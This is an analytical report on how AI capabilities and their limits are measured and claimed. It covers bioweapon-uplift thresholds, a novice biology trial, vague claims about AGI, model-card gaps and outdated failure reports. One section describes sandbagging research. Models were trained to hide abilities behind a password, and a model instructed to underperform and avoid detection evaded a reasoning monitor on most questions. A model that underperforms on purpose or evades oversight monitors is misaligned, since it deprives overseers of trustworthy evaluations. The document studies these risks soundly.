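A model can give significant help and still fall below CB-2 because of how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer version requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that speeds up an expert team but cannot replace its best members might meet the earlier threshold but not the newer one. Anthropic calls the change a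 clarification, and it may well be one, but anyone comparing its judgements over time needs to check which wording applied.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, a later model, after both automated tests and tests run by people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, highlights how much the company depends on the tests run by people. These tests can come closer to the real threat than a set of questions, but they are slow and outsiders can't easily repeat them. A review of published evidence can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but not what the model would have done with better elicitation.

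### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to give it to some novices and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that researchers commonly use in gene therapy.

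The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. To meet the main goal, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%).

The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it does not show that they made no difference.

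The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The trial rules out an effect as large as the researchers had planned for. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 13% on the success rate with models. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%. Under the trial's conditions, the models of mid-2025 did not enable a quarter of novices to complete the work.

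Other results suggest a modest benefit. With the models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that they chose after seeing the results, they combined all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate leaves room for anything from slight harm to substantial help. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

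Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and could do the steps as separate tasks. This strengthens an inability argument, because people who fail at the easier version would probably fail at the harder one. Other features could have hidden an effect of the models. Participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, and 40% of those with access to models never showed a model a picture of their work. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

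The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available only in its final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that the models of 2025 gave novices limited help, but not as evidence that a model from late 2026 gives none. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial does not show that the companies were wrong to do so.

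### Hiding an ability to test elicitation

Developers who make an inability argument assume that the testers would have found the ability if it were there. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can fail. The testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Researchers can check their methods for uncovering hidden abilities on a model that they already know has one. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2024, training models to perform a task well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough, and it sometimes restored other hidden abilities too. The method was less dependable without good examples. This is a serious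 limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model might be able to do something that no tester can demonstrate.

In a related test, OpenAI examined whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by Astra would be noticed. The company told the model to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring program then checked the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which the model had sandbagged. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same instructions, the monitor caught nearly all such cases.

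OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show what it could hide, not whether it would hide anything without being told to. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could deceive testers in this way. Any such evaluation provides weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested.

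Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out sandbagging, so developers need methods that can recover a hidden ability. Before relying on a low score, a developer could take a copy of the model, hide a harmless ability similar to the dangerous one in it, and ask its testers to find it without telling them what it was. The low score would be weak evidence that the dangerous ability is absent if the testers failed, and stronger evidence if they succeeded. Even then, an ability that researchers have hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one that nobody has yet learned how to bring out.

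## Why public discussion rarely names the gaps

To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer has to name a task, a score and a threshold. Claims made in public debate about AI don't have to include any of these, and two of the best-known claims of 2026 included none.

### Two announcements that AGI had arrived

In early September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and wrote, "AGI has arrived," in an X post quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. The post mentions the four years between ChatGPT and Astra, the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained the model, and the 400,000 more on their way, but gives no test result. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the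 year and that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Not long before the second, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. He told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

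In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that the missing piece might be continual learning, a gap that a tester could specify. Brockman replied that it does not matter how a system remembers things, as long as it "operates the way you would expect for a real AI". That may be sensible engineering, but it leaves each listener to decide what to expect. Brockman thought most people would place the threshold for AGI at the previous model, Astra or the next one.

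The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both claims a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and concluded that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's conversation game to Wozniak's coffee test, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test. Researchers had not yet tested Astra directly on some of the abilities involved, so the comparison with Turing's game, for example, relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it.

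OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition can be roughly tested. In November, human judges accepted Astra's work as equal to a professional's on 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are not a random sample of valuable work, but the result suggests that Astra was not AGI by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

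### Lived experience, wisdom and a creative spark

Statements about what AI lacks are often just as vague. An article in the Free Press Journal argues that the fundamental thing AI lacks is "genuine lived experience". AI can write movingly about grief but has never lost a parent. Many people would agree, but the claim doesn't predict that AI will fail at any task. The same article lists composing music and diagnosing diseases among the things AI now does surprisingly well without such experience.

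TechRadar's *AI can write emails and summarize meetings* (2026) lists five things that AI still can't do, including both lived experience and counting the letters in "strawberry". Anyone can test the counting, although the writer says only that her attempts had mixed results and does not name the model versions. Another entry, replacing a therapist, combines several claims. Researchers could measure whether a model judges a patient's risk as well as a trained professional does. Whether it can step in during a crisis depends on what its developer and the law allow. Whether it needs to have suffered to help is a question about what therapy is.

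Specialists can be vague about the gaps too. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to adopt the term AGI, as saying that Astra lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another of those researchers, makes a claim that is easier to test. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing than today's models, and both can be measured.

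Reviews of new models sometimes mix vague verdicts with specific complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in late November and described it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He explains that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work, complained more specifically that Astra stopped too soon when asked to build a complete program. But on the alignment tasks in GDPx, Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting, which most people would call wise. "Wisdom" seems to cover at least two abilities, and the model may be good at one and bad at the other.

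Most of these remarks could be made testable, though the person who made them might not accept the result:

| Public statement | A version that a test could refute |
|---|---|
| "AGI has arrived" | On a random sample of 1,000 paid tasks, judges who don't know which is which prefer a named model's work to a professional's more than half the time |
| The model has "very low wisdom" | Given 200 short, ambiguous requests, a named model does what the user meant in fewer than 80% |
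| The model lacks a creative spark | Experts who don't know the source rate a named model's research ideas below those of an average colleague |
| AI has no lived experience | None, because the claim is about what AI is and not about what it can do |

Other people do name tasks. Ajeya Cotra, ARC Prize and Benjie Holson all published theirs before they knew the results, and AISI suggested what would count as evidence of progress on each limitation in its catalogue. Gary Marcus answered Huang's announcement by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Precise claims were therefore available in the same argument, though this leaves open how often people use them.

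### Has anyone counted?

Researchers have studied news coverage of AI at length, but they have mostly measured its tone and topics. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes one analysis that found New York Times coverage moved from optimism towards criticism over 30 years, and another that measured the sentiment of 2,240 articles in German newspapers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover the risks of AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) extracts the moral of each news story and finds a cautionary bias in North America. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) confirms that most such studies map themes or sentiment.

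None of these studies appears to have counted how often articles that say AI cannot do something also specify the task, the conditions, the criterion of success and the system. The belief that public discussion rarely names the gaps is therefore an impression. The examples above fit it, but there are only a few, and several are about a single model launch.

Researchers could do the count fairly easily by drawing 1,000 articles at random, picking out every statement that AI can or cannot do something, and having two people record which of the four parts each statement includes. They would need to include statements about what AI can do, because journalists may be just as vague in those. If so, the vagueness would be a feature of writing about technology in general and would need no special explanation.

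### Do developers keep quiet about limits?

If the impression is right, one explanation is that companies gain customers and investors by showing what their models do well. The coverage of Astra's launch fits this. The Tribune repeats three scores from OpenAI's announcement (98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench) but omits the lower ARC-AGI-3 score of 62.7%. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI published graphs of nine benchmarks, and Mowshowitz thinks the company chose them partly to make its models look cheap for their performance. Altman did mention a weakness, but only in general terms, writing that there was more work to do on "making the models nice to work with".

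OpenAI states some limits much more exactly in Astra's system card, the technical document it publishes about a model's safety. For the biology tests, for instance, it gives both scores and thresholds, but low scores there help the company release the model. Fried reports that OpenAI also acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and called the decline serious, although this disclosure did not help the company. So developers can describe a gap precisely, and they seem most likely to do so when a safety decision depends on it.

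Broader evidence comes from *model cards*, the standard descriptions that developers publish with their models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards, but the limitations section in only 17.4%. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Only 27.2% of all the limitations sections discussed the limits of the model itself, as opposed to discussing its data or giving a general disclaimer. Multiplying 17.4% by 27.2% suggests that fewer than one card in 20 discussed the model's own limits.

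Later, smaller studies had similar findings. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed 500 cards by hand and found that 96% gave no details of bias, risks and limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that developers often mention limitations but rarely describe them in depth.

These studies provide good evidence that developers seldom document limits, but little evidence about why. Most models on Hugging Face come from researchers, hobbyists and small firms, and Liang and colleagues collected their data in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Hugging Face's own research found that people consider the limitations section one of the two hardest to write, so difficulty may explain the blank sections better than self-interest does. Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those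 models rose moderately compared with similar models, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of describing limits.

Developers may also not know where the gaps are. Formosa Deportiva quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models improve. Companies do have an incentive to show their models' strengths, but its effect on how they describe weaknesses is conjecture.

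### Do critics prefer claims that nobody can refute?

Critics may avoid naming specific tasks that AI can't do because they could be proved wrong in public, a risk they don't run by saying that AI lacks true understanding. There is less evidence for this explanation than for the one about developers, because nobody has published a study of critics' motives.

People do make claims that no test can refute. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses a well-known example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a model which learns only from text cannot learn meaning. The conclusion follows if meaning is a relation between words and the world outside language, but we can't infer from it how well such a model will perform on a task that consists entirely of text. A program could translate flawlessly and still, by this definition, have no access to meaning.

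Bender and Koller made a careful argument about the word "meaning", but Bowman found that later papers cited it as if it were a result about model performance. In one case, researchers used it to justify a new training method, although their method also used only text and so could not have solved the problem the argument raised.

Bowman suggests that researchers who worry about biased or harmful systems may be tempted to exaggerate the systems' limits, in the hope of discouraging companies from using them. He does not present evidence that researchers do this.

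Several prominent critics have made claims that others could test, which counts against the explanation that critics stay vague to avoid a test. Marcus agreed to a bet on ten tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues published exact scores on Blocksworld, which let others show that newer models did better. Writers who say that AI has no lived experience may not be avoiding a test either. They may think that experience and responsibility matter more than performance, so a list of tasks would miss their point.

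### How failures go out of date

A precise statement of failure can become misleading within months. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 100% between March and November 2026, although the harness also changed. Academic publishing often takes longer. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes how findings can be partly outdated by the time they have been written up, peer reviewed and published.

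Bowman measured this delay for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. He randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing models of this type. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the published analysis was nearly three years. In that time, scores on one version of the Winograd schemas rose from slightly below chance for BERT to 96% for a newer model, DeBERTa.

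He calls the result *underclaiming*, which means implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are. His clearest case is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, halving the error rate. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in "current deep learning systems".

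Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state three things:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much weaker than the best available
- whether the testers designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

The third matters because a tester who keeps only the questions that a model gets wrong can make almost any model score zero. Humanity's Last Exam did this to some extent, because its makers tried each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The University of Sydney's headline, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), was accurate in January, but the low scores partly reflected this selection. By September, the AGI Society listed a score of 57.2% for Astra with tools.

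A more recent case is the Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. In June 2026, news sites reported a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which language models did badly at longer versions of the task. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes the models as advanced. Digital Today's *ChatGPT, Claude stumble in attention test, raising questions for AGI* names them as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and reports that the researchers saw a possible structural limit of today's transformers. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that critics objected that the models were out of date.

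SciTechDaily's *Even GPT-5 Failed This Human Attention Test* (2026) indicates that a newer model failed too, so this is not a clear example of underclaiming. But GPT-5 was itself ten months old by then. The study may have found a lasting weakness, which someone could check by giving the same test to Astra or Fable 5.2. Until someone does, the result concerns the models the researchers tested and does not establish a limit of transformers.

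Bowman's sample was small, but Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited more recent work in *Frontier Lag* and describe the same problem. Readers of studies that test language models in applied fields want to know what AI can do now, but according to *Frontier Lag*, these studies measure what older, cheaper and less well-elicited models could do months or years earlier.

There is therefore strong evidence that claims about specific failures quickly go out of date, but the idea that writers respond by staying vague is conjecture. Vagueness would also be a poor response, because a claim that includes the model and the date doesn't become false when a better model arrives. "In March 2026 no model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3" is still true, and a reader can see how old it is.

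### Do the gaps that people can name close first?

The explanations so far blame someone's incentives or habits. Another possibility is that vagueness is a by-product of progress. The argument runs as follows:

1. To specify a gap, someone has to name a task and say what counts as success.
2. With a criterion of success, people can usually score attempts at the task.
3. Developers can train a model on anything they can score. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a higher score.
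4. Gaps that people have specified therefore tend to close sooner than those they have not.
5. At any given time, the gaps that are still open are mostly ones that nobody has managed to describe.

As a hypothetical example of how strong the effect could be, suppose AI has 100 gaps, 50 specified and 50 vague. Each year, 60% of the remaining specified gaps close, but only 20% of the remaining vague ones do. After two years, 8 specified gaps and 32 vague ones remain. The vague share has risen from 50% to 80% without anyone describing gaps less carefully.

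The individual steps have some support. Axios quotes an interviewee who says that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". Bowman remarks that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try not to carry over failures. Cotra thinks that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. But nobody appears to have tested the whole argument, so it too is conjecture.

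One objection is that many clearly specified tasks remain undone, such as planning a wedding or reliably doing Figure's three chores in unfamiliar homes. A defender can reply that a criterion helps developers only if they can apply it easily and often. A model can attempt a mathematics problem 10,000 times in a day, but planning a wedding produces one result after most of a year.

That reply saves the fourth step but weakens the fifth. If gaps stay open because testing them takes a lot of work, critics still have plenty of precise gaps to name, and the argument no longer explains why they would choose vague ones. Some gaps also stay open even when answers are easy to score. A short program can check whether a solution to one of Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles is the shortest possible, yet Astra usually failed to find a shortest solution. Perhaps no developer has cared enough to train for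 it.

The remaining vague gaps are also hard to use as evidence about AI. A gap comes off the list when a system passes the test for it, so a vague gap, which has no test, stays on the list even after it closes. In the invented example, suppose that specified and vague gaps both close at the same 60% a year. After two years, people would still list 8 specified gaps and all 50 vague ones. Vague gaps would make up 86% of the list even though AI systems had acquired most of the abilities in question.

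To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers could ask people who made vague claims in lists published in 2023 to write a test for each claim, without first trying the test on any model. If current models failed most of the tests, the claims would describe real gaps that are slow to close, as the selection argument predicts. If the models passed most of them, the claims would have stayed on the lists because they were too vague for anyone to show that the gaps had closed.

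### What vagueness costs

Policymakers need to know when a rule should take effect, which can be hard to tell if it depends on an undefined word. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but Siegler points out that the two companies could not agree on what that meant. The agreement no longer includes that trigger. A law that applied to "AGI" would have the same weakness, and courts would have to settle the meaning. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is easier to apply because it describes what a model would have to do.

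Officials can also prepare too late if they rely on outdated reports of what AI cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a hacking test, and Astra, the next flagship, scored 100% on the same test. An official who had read only that AI was poor at this kind of attack would have had little warning. Bowman adds that when a company sees a system working well, it has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

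The harm to workers is mostly inferred, since no study cited here has measured it. A graphic designer who hears that AI lacks creativity might feel safe, even though agents do relatively well at logos and advertisements on the Remote Labor Index. Someone learning to make 3D models of buildings might give up after hearing that AGI has arrived, even though such projects are still especially difficult for agents. Dated results for their own kind of work would help both of them more.

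The lack of an agreed definition of AGI affects forecasters most directly, because they cannot score a prediction about an undefined event. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Brockman places its arrival around 2026, and Bach thinks it has not happened. Two forecasters could agree on what AI systems will be able to do in each of the next ten years and still give dates for AGI that are years apart. A reader who averaged their answers would learn more about how people use the word than about when anything will happen.
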